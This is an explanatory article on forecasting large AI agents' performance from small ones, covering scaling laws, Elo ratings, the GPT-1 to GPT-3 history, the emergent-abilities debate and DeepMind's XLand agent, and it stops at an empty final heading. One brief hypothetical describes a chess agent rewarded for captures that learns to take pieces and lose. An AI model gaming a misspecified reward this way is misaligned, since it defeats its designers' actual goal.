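# Extrapolating from small proof-of-concept agents to larger ones

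## Predicting a large agent from a small one: the argument and its terms

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps to reach a goal. Examples include programs that play chess, steer a robot, or book a trip by clicking through websites. Researchers usually start with a small, weak agent, a proof of concept, to show that a training method works at all. The next step is to forecast how good a much larger agent would be if it trained in the same way for longer and on more kinds of task. Scaling extrapolation means predicting a larger system's performance from a trend measured on smaller ones. Builders of language models rely on it to plan expensive training runs. Its use for agents is less settled, but forecasters apply it there too. In 2021, DeepMind announced an agent that could play many unfamiliar games in a virtual world named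 XLand. In *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, Daniel Kokotajlo likened it to GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, and expected bigger versions to get smoothly better.

### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a learner that isn't told what to do and must find out by trial which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, whose count is the model's size) so that actions with good results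 become more likely.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, another chapter of the same book, gives a simple example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive home to recharge. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If one working day counts as one attempt, or episode, a robot that collects seven cans and runs flat once has an episode return (the total reward for the attempt) of 4. Driving home earns nothing immediately, but it may be the best action when the battery is low because it avoids a rescue. The agent has to learn this from rewards that arrive later.

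Imitation learning doesn't use a reward. The designers record what an expert does in each situation during a task and train the network to do the same. This works as long as the agent stays in situations the expert encountered. ALVINN, an early neural network, learned to drive a van from recordings of human driving. Its builders noticed that because a human driver never strays far from the path, the recordings didn't show how to get back to it.

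The difference between the two methods matters for forecasting. A set of demonstrations stays the same throughout training, much as a body of text does for a language model, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data, which change whenever its policy changes. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why trends from language models may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their other reason is that designers choose rewards case by case, so an agent's total reward need not rise evenly with its skill.

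### What it means to scale an agent

Scaling an agent means enlarging its network, training it for longer, or training it in a larger and more varied set of environments. Forecasters often mean all three at once.

Training compute combines a network's size and training time into a single number, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Zheng and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the FLOP a network uses per frame (one observation of the game) by the number of frames. A network that uses 10 million FLOP per frame and sees 10 billion frames has used 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. If the network uses ten times as many FLOP per frame and trains on ten times as many frames, training compute grows a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude. The division of compute between size and training also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language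 Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found diminishing returns when either the network or the data grew alone. A network eight times as large needed roughly five times the data.

This sum does not include environment variety. An agent can spend its 10 billion frames on one maze or on a million mazes for the same compute, but the results may be very different. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what larger networks gain, Gwern Branwen (2020) gives the example of video games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Variety also has no obvious unit, since a thousand mazes that differ only in wall colour are hardly a thousand problems. *Proposal*, a forum post on scaling laws for generalization in reinforcement learning,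 identifies this varying complexity of problems as a key difference from language modelling.

### The inference in five premises

The argument from a small agent to a large one needs five premises, any of which can be false while the other four are true.

1. The method works at small scale on varied tasks. A program may play one board game superbly, improve predictably with compute and attract all the money it needs, and still give no grounds for a forecast about anything except that game.

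2. Performance rises smoothly along the scaled axes. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why it may not, using StarPilot, a shooting game that pays 1 point for each enemy destroyed. An average of 5 or 10 points takes some ability at aiming and dodging, but an agent with that ability needs little more to reach 15 or 20. More training does help here. The early scores are just a poor guide to how much.

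3. The curve continues over the range predicted. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their language-model trends over more than six orders of magnitude, and still noted that the curves must flatten at some point, because the error cannot fall below zero.

4. The measured quantity tracks the capability of interest. If designers reward a chess agent for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces and lose the game, and its captures could follow a flawless curve all the while. Milder versions are common. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two language models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside it one got better where the other got worse.

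5. Someone pays for the scaling and keeps the same method. After GPT-3, a language model that cost several million dollars to train by contemporary estimates, Branwen reported that many researchers found the idea of a hundredfold larger project absurd. Had they prevailed, the forecast for such a model would have stayed untested. A change of method midway spoils the test too, since the success of the new system is then no evidence for the old curve.

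A proof of concept bears mainly on premise 1. It provides only one data point. Establishing a trend requires training agents of different sizes in the same way, then testing the trend on an agent outside the fitted range. Zheng and colleagues consider that test central to any such study and find it lacking in earlier work on reinforcement learning. A forecaster with only one small agent must therefore borrow a trend from elsewhere, usually from language models, and justify applying it to the agent.

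### Three shapes of curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links performance to model size, data or compute. Agent forecasts mostly draw on three shapes.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a constant factor multiplies the other by a constant factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one to the loss of language models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better:

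L = (C<sub>c</sub> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here C is the training compute and C<sub>c</sub> a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89.

In a log-linear law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

score = a + b × log<sub>10</sub> C

For the game StarPilot, Zheng and colleagues found b to be about 241 points on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength.

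A sigmoid curve is S-shaped: it rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use this form for the share of problems that a language model solves:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been achieved, and B sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

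The table shows the values each shape gives as compute increases a thousandfold. The exponent of 0.050 and the slope of 241 come from the fits above. The starting values and the whole sigmoid column are made up. The sigmoid uses R<sub>0</sub> = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C<sub>mid</sub> at ten times the initial compute.

| Compute | Power law: loss | Log-linear law: Elo | Sigmoid: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
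| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 241 | 40.0% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 482 | 56.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 723 | 59.6% |

The top three rows of the sigmoid column lie on a straight line, about 16 percentage points apart. A forecaster who had only those rows would fit a log-linear law with no visible error and predict about 73% for the last row. That is well above the ceiling, but the first three rows show no sign that a ceiling exists. This is how premise 3 fails in practice, and fitting the same three points more carefully would not help.

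One system can also pass through several regimes as compute increases. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained agents of many sizes to play Hex. Below a certain amount of compute, they did no better than random play. Above it, their strength climbed steadily until it levelled off at perfect play. A forecaster who looked only at the weakest agents would have concluded that compute made no difference.

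### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess, and they recur in work on agents because they sidestep the trouble with raw scores. The gap between two players' ratings fixes the expected win rate of the player with the higher one:

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−gap/400</sup>)

With no gap, the win rate is 50%. With a gap of 80 points, the stronger player wins about 61% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.2</sup>) ≈ 1/1.631 ≈ 0.61. With a gap of 400 points, it wins about 91% of the time.

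Zheng and colleagues turn a single-player game into a contest by having two agents play the same set of levels separately. On each level, the agent with the higher return wins. Only the order of the returns counts, so it doesn't matter that going from 5 points to 10 was hard and going from 15 to 20 was easy. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how language-model agents use compute when answering, adds a useful reference slope of 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, which is what an agent gains by making independent attempts and keeping the best. The best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt ten times in eleven, or 91%, which is the expected win rate for a 400-point Elo lead.

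Elo also has limits. As Jones points out, it assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, then A will tend to beat C; this is false in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are worthless. Ratings are also relative, so adding 500 to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Zheng and colleagues concede that a rating within a closed league is not directly tied to the task itself. An Elo curve can predict which of two agents will do better on a level but not whether either can finish the game, which raises the worry in premise 4 again.

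### Smooth and discontinuous gains

A gain is smooth if it is close to what the trend in smaller systems predicted, and discontinuous if it is much larger or more sudden. Both terms require an earlier trend, so if only one small agent exists, a much better successor may be surprising, but neither term applies to it.

A jump in compute can easily be mistaken for a jump in performance. If a laboratory uses a hundred times more compute than anyone before, its new system may look like a break with the past even when it lies exactly on the existing curve of performance against compute. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2, and in Branwen's reading its performance still followed the trend of the smaller models.

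In the opposite case, performance rises while compute stays the same. Khatri and colleagues changed the numerical precision of only the last layer in their system, and the fitted ceiling on the share of problems solved rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, no amount of extra compute would have taken the old version past 0.52. The improvement came from a better method, and a forecaster who credited it to scale would overestimate the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

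The choice of measure can also make a smooth gain look sudden. Suppose a task has twenty steps, any mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the agent's error rate per step, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The error rate follows a power law, while the chance of finishing the task rises from about 1% to 12% to 36%. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would see an agent go from almost never succeeding to succeeding 12% of the time after a single tenfold increase in compute. Whether that counts as discontinuous depends on which trend the forecaster had been following, and for long tasks people often care about whether the agent finishes.

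The recorded cases, from GPT-1 in 2018 to the language-model agents of 2026, differ in almost every detail, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. What was the small system? What did its builders or their successors scale up (for example, the network, the training time or the variety of environments), and by what factor? What did they measure, and did they measure it on held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used in training? Did the larger system do what the trend implied?

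## GPT-1 to GPT-3: the language-model precedent

GPT-1 and its successors were language models, neural networks that predict how a text continues, rather than agents that act in an environment. They come first among the cases because forecasters took from them the pattern of a small proof of concept followed by larger versions. Kokotajlo's comparison of the XLand agent to GPT-1 implied that something like GPT-2 and GPT-3 would follow, and later predictions of a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning rely on the same history.

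### From fine-tuning to few-shot learning

GPT-1 appeared in 2018 with about 100 million parameters. OpenAI trained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books according to *GPT* (2018), a set of notes on the original paper. The model learned by predicting each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Training took a month on eight graphics processors, which OpenAI listed among the project's drawbacks. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for particular jobs, such as answering questions about a passage, by training it further on labelled examples of each job.

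GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tested the model on reading comprehension, translation, summarization and question answering without fine-tuning, and plotted the scores against model size. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but most of its scores were poor. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

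In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This agrees with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports, since one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the total training compute for GPT-2.

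| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training compute | Usual way of giving it a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | about 100 million | over 7,000 books | one month on 8 processors | fine-tuning on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | no published total found | a text prompt, without fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | a prompt with solved examples |

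The last column shows the change that impressed people most. In few-shot learning, the user writes some solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters don't change. In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted random symbols between the letters of a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so the model was probably picking up the task from the prompt, although Brown and colleagues couldn't rule out that some were in the training data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this kind of learning as mostly absent in GPT-2.

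Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, the number of parameters grew more than a thousandfold. The amount and variety of training text also grew, as did the length of text the model could read at once, so a trend across the three models reflects several causes. Most of the evidence about scale in this case comes from a cleaner comparison by Brown and colleagues. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters (roughly the size of GPT-1) to 175 billion, on the same 300 billion tokens.

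### What researchers predicted and what they noticed later

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Under their compute law, a hundred times more compute should multiply the loss by about 0.79. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues extended the trend by those two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it, so the forecast held outside the range of the data behind it.

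Kaplan and colleagues had also estimated where their compute scaling law would break down. At large enough scale, the law predicted a lower loss than the amount of training text in use could support, so it had to fail at some point, probably near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that much compute.

Their advice on how to spend compute held up less well. It called for about five times the parameters but only twice the data for each tenfold increase in compute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes models as large as GPT-3 to this advice. In 2022, DeepMind researchers argued that models needed more data than the advice called for. Their model Chinchilla used about as much compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters. The forecast of GPT-3's loss was right for the way OpenAI trained it, but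 OpenAI could have got a better result by using the same compute to train a smaller model on more data.

No comparable forecast existed for abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth loss might hide qualitative changes, much as steady economic growth can hide the technologies that drive it. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve strongly with scale, but did not predict by how much. Branwen, who became one of the most vocal advocates of scaling, admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had expected the loss curve itself to bend by 100 billion parameters, and he calls the few-shot learning unpredicted. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

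In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that the first consensus on GPT-3 was disappointment, but that six months later researchers were saying they had expected it all along. This is one partisan's recollection, but it is a good reason to count only dated forecasts.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores worked less well than extrapolating from loss. In early 2020, critics of scaling pointed out that doubling model size from 8 to 17 billion parameters had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that scaling up by further orders of magnitude was not the way forward. If every doubling had added 1.5 points, GPT-3 would have scored about 5 points above the 17-billion-parameter model's 68%. It scored 8 points higher without examples and 18 points higher with them, though some of the larger gain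 came from the examples making it clear that the answer should be a single word.

The eight models improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, but arithmetic was a clear exception. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Memorization is unlikely to explain these scores, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17.

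### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden gain

A ten-token answer that earns credit only if every token is right is like the earlier example of a twenty-step task. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>10</sup>. The loss on each token is −ln p.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
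|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The largest fall in loss, from 0.69 to 0.22, adds only 11 points to the score, while the smallest, from 0.11 to 0.01, adds 55. Most of the improvement in loss has therefore already happened by the time the benchmark score starts to rise quickly. The early progress is also hard to detect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

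A model's ability at a task can also jump while its loss barely changes, however the task is scored, because the loss in a scaling law is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model suddenly goes from failing at sums to getting them all right, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, which is too small to see on a curve with values around 2. Branwen makes a related point in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that learning another fact lowers the loss a lot, while learning to reason only rarely helps predict the next token.

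If all-or-nothing scoring fully explains the jump, a forecaster can predict the gain by tracking per-token probability on the task itself. But if an ability can appear abruptly while the average changes smoothly, tracking the average won't help, and small models' results on the task may not show that the ability is coming either.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper gives dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>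 FLOP did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem helped only models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or more.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and scores had stayed flat across several orders of magnitude of scale. Brown and colleagues suspected the method was at fault, either because the network read text in only one direction or because it learned by predicting the next token, and they proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute. PaLM scored above chance, so the flat scores had not shown a limit of the method.

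Wei and colleagues also reported evidence that their thresholds are not fixed. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with nearly three times the parameters, was near random, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions worked only from 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour at 11 billion. The threshold also depends on how accurate a model must be before an ability counts as having emerged. Wei and colleagues counted three-digit addition as emerging in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, although that model still got more than 90% of the sums wrong.

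In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. They used the arithmetic above, with per-token loss falling as a power law in model size. Raising the resulting probability of a correct token to the power of the answer's length produces curves much like the published ones. They conceded that errors on successive tokens aren't independent.

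Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance appeared to jump as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, were right more often than chance.

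Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, supported the same conclusion. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other was multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The same change moves the Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

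"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis. It leaves open whether language models can have such abilities, so its title is stronger than its conclusion. None of its tests held back the largest model and forecast its score from the smaller ones, which is what a forecaster needs.

GPT-3's subtraction scores suggest that whole-answer scoring explains only part of the jump. On three-digit problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10%, and the largest model, 13 times the size, scored 94%. The answers usually have about three digits, so if the digits were independent, accuracy per digit rose from less than 46% to 98%. That is a smaller change than the one in whole-answer scores, but it is still large. The general loss law, in which doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%,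 gave no reason to expect it.

Wei replied in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for arithmetic, only the right answer matters. That's a fair point about usefulness, but it leaves open whether the gain was predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, addressed forecasting more directly, telling the magazine that the mirage paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

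A forecaster could predict a partial-credit metric perfectly and still be unable to convert it into the score that people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Token edit distance improved steadily with scale and then leveled off, and it correlated poorly with the share of words that models got exactly right.

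*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found jumps that appear under several metrics. It plotted models' MMLU results against the loss they had reached in training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. Knowing that level in advance would help with forecasting, because the compute needed to reach a given loss is predictable. So far, though, finding the level requires training a model past it.

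*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models were trained on addition many times, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance details of a training run. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, with little in between, even under a continuous measure of error. If large models behave like this, even a perfect forecast could give only the odds that a particular run will acquire an ability. Developers rarely train a large model a second time. Brown and colleagues, for example, discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in its training data, but they couldn't afford to train it again.

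*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganization inside the model. Both studies used small models, so they show that sudden change can be real, but not how often it explains the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a metric's mathematical form can't settle the matter alone, because it also matters whether the score reflects mastery of the task.

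Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that many jumps are partly due to scoring, and their advice to forecasters to use continuous metrics and large test sets is sound. But later evidence doesn't support the stronger view that every ability improves smoothly when measured properly.

### Why the precedent held, and what a reward-trained agent lacks

The loss forecast worked under unusually favourable conditions, starting with a dense training signal. Every token in the training text has a known right answer, so GPT-3 received about 300 billion separate corrections. An agent that learns from reward may take a thousand actions and get a single number at the end, without learning which actions earned it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* borrows the computer scientist Yann LeCun's image of learning from raw data as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Reward is less sparse in some games,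 which award points every few seconds, but it rarely comes close to one correction per decision.

The training text also already existed. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained nearly a trillion words, and GPT-3's training used less than half of the filtered version. People had written it for their own purposes, and it happened to include arithmetic, translations and quizzes, so a larger dataset brought more variety with little extra work. A reward-trained agent instead produces its own data, in environments that its builders have to make.

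Finally, all three models were trained on the same objective, predicting the next token. GPT-3's network differed from GPT-2's mainly in a more efficient pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a token's prediction draws on earlier tokens. Loss on the same text therefore measured the same thing in small and large models, so researchers could use the trend across small models to predict the loss of a large one. An agent's designers can also keep the learning algorithm fixed, but the reward is harder to keep fixed because 10 points in one game aren't comparable to 10 points in another. A reward-trained agent usually lacks the dense signal and the ready-made corpus, and it keeps a common objective only while its builders stay within one family of tasks.

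Other kinds of agent are closer to the language-model precedent. An imitation learner gets a correction for every recorded action, as a language model does for every token, but someone has to record the demonstrations first. An agent built on a language model has all the advantages of next-token prediction in its first stage of training, but loses some of them when reward training begins.

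## XLand (2021): the agent compared to GPT-1

DeepMind announced XLand in July 2021. Its summary, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, gave a shortage of varied training tasks as a major reason earlier agents were so narrow. AlphaZero, for example, beat the champion programs in chess, shogi and Go, but had to learn each game separately and from scratch. XLand has a program that can generate billions of different tasks, which take the place of the existing text a language model trains on.

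### Worlds, games and goals

Each task in XLand combines a world, a game and some other players. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a world is a walled landscape with floors at different heights, some joined by ramps. A program builds the landscape from tiles, placing only those that fit their neighbours, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10<sup>16</sup> layouts. One to three players start in the world, each with a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

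The game gives each player a goal made of predicates, which are statements about the world that are true or false at any moment. Predicates use four relations (near, on, see and hold) between players, objects and coloured floors, and XLand has 212 of them. "And" joins predicates into an option, and "or" joins the options into a goal. Take these four predicates:

- A: the player is holding the purple sphere.
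- B: the player is near the yellow sphere.
- C: the player can see the opponent.
- D: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

One possible goal is "(A and B) or (B and C and D)". If a true predicate counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

r = max[min(A, B), min(B, C, D)]

A player who stands by the yellow sphere and watches an empty-handed opponent earns 1 point per step through the second option. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, D becomes 0 and the points stop, unless the player gets hold of the purple sphere. An episode has 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so a return of 450 means the player met its goal half the time.

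Familiar games such as hide and seek fit this scheme, with one player's goal being to see the opponent and the other's being not to be seen. With up to three options of three predicates each, XLand can produce more than 10<sup>37</sup> different two-player games.

The agent sees the world from its own position as an image of 72 by 96 pixels. It also receives its last action, whether it is holding anything, and its goal. The network receives the goal as a table of codes rather than sentences, although DeepMind's summary calls it a text description. The agent doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

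The agent's network has a part that processes images, a memory, and a module that estimates how much reward each option would bring. In one test, the agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The agent then switched to another of its options, which was to put the pyramid next to the sphere.

### How DeepMind trained the agent

Most randomly chosen tasks are useless for training because the agent either never earns a reward or already earns plenty, so DeepMind filtered them. Before a task entered training, the agent and a control policy that acted at random each attempted it ten times. The task then had to pass three tests. The settings below are examples from Stooke and colleagues, with returns on a scale from 0 to 900.

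| Test | Example of a setting | Tasks it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely scores high | no return above 450 in ten attempts | those that are too easy |
| The agent reliably beats random actions | by more than 2 points in all ten attempts | those that are too hard |
| Random actions score poorly | an average return below 5 | those that need no skill |

The best settings change as the agent improves, so DeepMind trained a population of agents in parallel, each with its own settings. Every 100 million steps, the training program looked for an agent that did at least as well as another on several measures and clearly better overall. It replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copy's settings. Over time, the surviving agents trained on more competitive games against stronger opponents, without a planned curriculum.

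DeepMind repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation started with fresh networks. For its first 4 billion steps, it learned partly from reward and partly by imitating the action probabilities of the best agent from the previous generation (distillation). That agent also joined the pool of opponents.

In the first two generations, the goal flipped whenever an agent achieved it, so an agent that had just brought two objects together then had to separate them. This taught agents to change things in the world. Under the ordinary reward, where the goal stays fixed, an agent that can't see its score risks losing points whenever it moves something.

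### What the final agent could do

Each agent in the fifth generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion steps. At 900 steps per episode, that is about 220 million episodes, or more than 800 years of play. Each agent attempted each task an average of 65 times.

DeepMind tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks, made by pairing 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players. No test world or game appeared in training, and the researchers also excluded training games that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects. The agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible for humans too. Most required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the target out of reach.

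A single rewarded step out of 900 counts as "some reward", so this result shows how rarely the agent failed completely, not how well it played. To measure how well it played, Stooke and colleagues divided its score on each game by an estimate of the best score that a fixed set of agents they had trained earlier could get. The final agent's median was 112%, and it reached at least 82% on nine games out of ten. DeepMind chose this measure because nobody knows the best possible score for most XLand games. It shows that the final agent typically beat DeepMind's other agents, but not how close it came to perfect play. The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, such as capture the flag and king of the hill. The agent's average return on these was 585, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get.

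Some of the agent's behaviour looked flexible. One hand-made world had a pyramid on a high floor and no ramp, a situation the training program never generated. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another world, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others while those two stayed apart. It shuffled them for most of a minute until the arrangement was right, then stopped. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviour often seems accidental, though it occurs consistently.

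The agent never scored on six of the 42 hand-made tasks. Three kinds of failure stand out:

- **Gaps.** To reach an object across a chasm, the agent had to build a ramp over it. It managed this with a narrow gap, but with a wider one it fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had a place from which escape was impossible.
- **Several ramps.** The agent could sometimes build one ramp, but it failed when it had to climb several floors and needed a ramp for each.
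- **Leading another player.** A co-player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent's goal was to get it onto a certain floor. The agent only had to walk there. But it couldn't see the co-player's goal, and it didn't experiment to find out how the co-player would react.

Extra training on a single task raised the agent's return from 39% to 77% of the maximum on a selection of the hand-made tasks. This took 100 million more steps, or about half an hour. An untrained network given the same half hour reached 9% and usually earned nothing. The agent also learned to lead the co-player in the easier version of that task, so its network could represent the skill even though its original training had not taught it.

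### The parts that made it work

A forecaster needs to know how much of this performance came from scale and how much from DeepMind's other design choices. Stooke and colleagues tested the design choices with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

At the start of training, agents learned no meaningful policy without the flipping goals and the task filter. With both, new agents earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps.

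For later training, the researchers compared agents' 10th-percentile normalised scores, which measure performance on their weaker games. Replacing the evolving population with the best of eight independent agents cut this score by about 20%. Using a simpler network as well cut it by roughly another 30%. Removing only the task filter cut it by about 65%. These runs lasted 20 billion steps, a tenth of the final generation's training, so the percentages might differ in full-length runs.

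Agents trained without the filter drew on the same enormous space of tasks for the same number of steps, but scored only about a third as high. More kinds of task helped only when the filter selected the ones the agent could currently learn from. Anyone who forecasts better results from more varied environments is therefore also assuming that the selection method will keep working as the number of environments grows.

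Some of the progress between generations also came from changes in method. After two generations with flipping goals, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of test tasks, but its median score was 79% and its 10th-percentile score was 23%. The third generation quickly passed those scores once DeepMind switched to the ordinary reward. Restarting also helped, because when DeepMind kept the fourth generation running after starting the fifth, the fifth pulled ahead even when both had trained for the same time. Extending the fourth generation's curve would have underestimated the progress.

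These results do not amount to a scaling law. Stooke and colleagues show that scores rose as training continued, and that later versions of the final agent were better at both hiding and seeking than earlier ones, but they fitted no formula to these gains. They also reported no experiment that varied the size of the network, so XLand offered no trend for network size, one of the three things Kokotajlo expected to scale.

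### Kokotajlo's forecast

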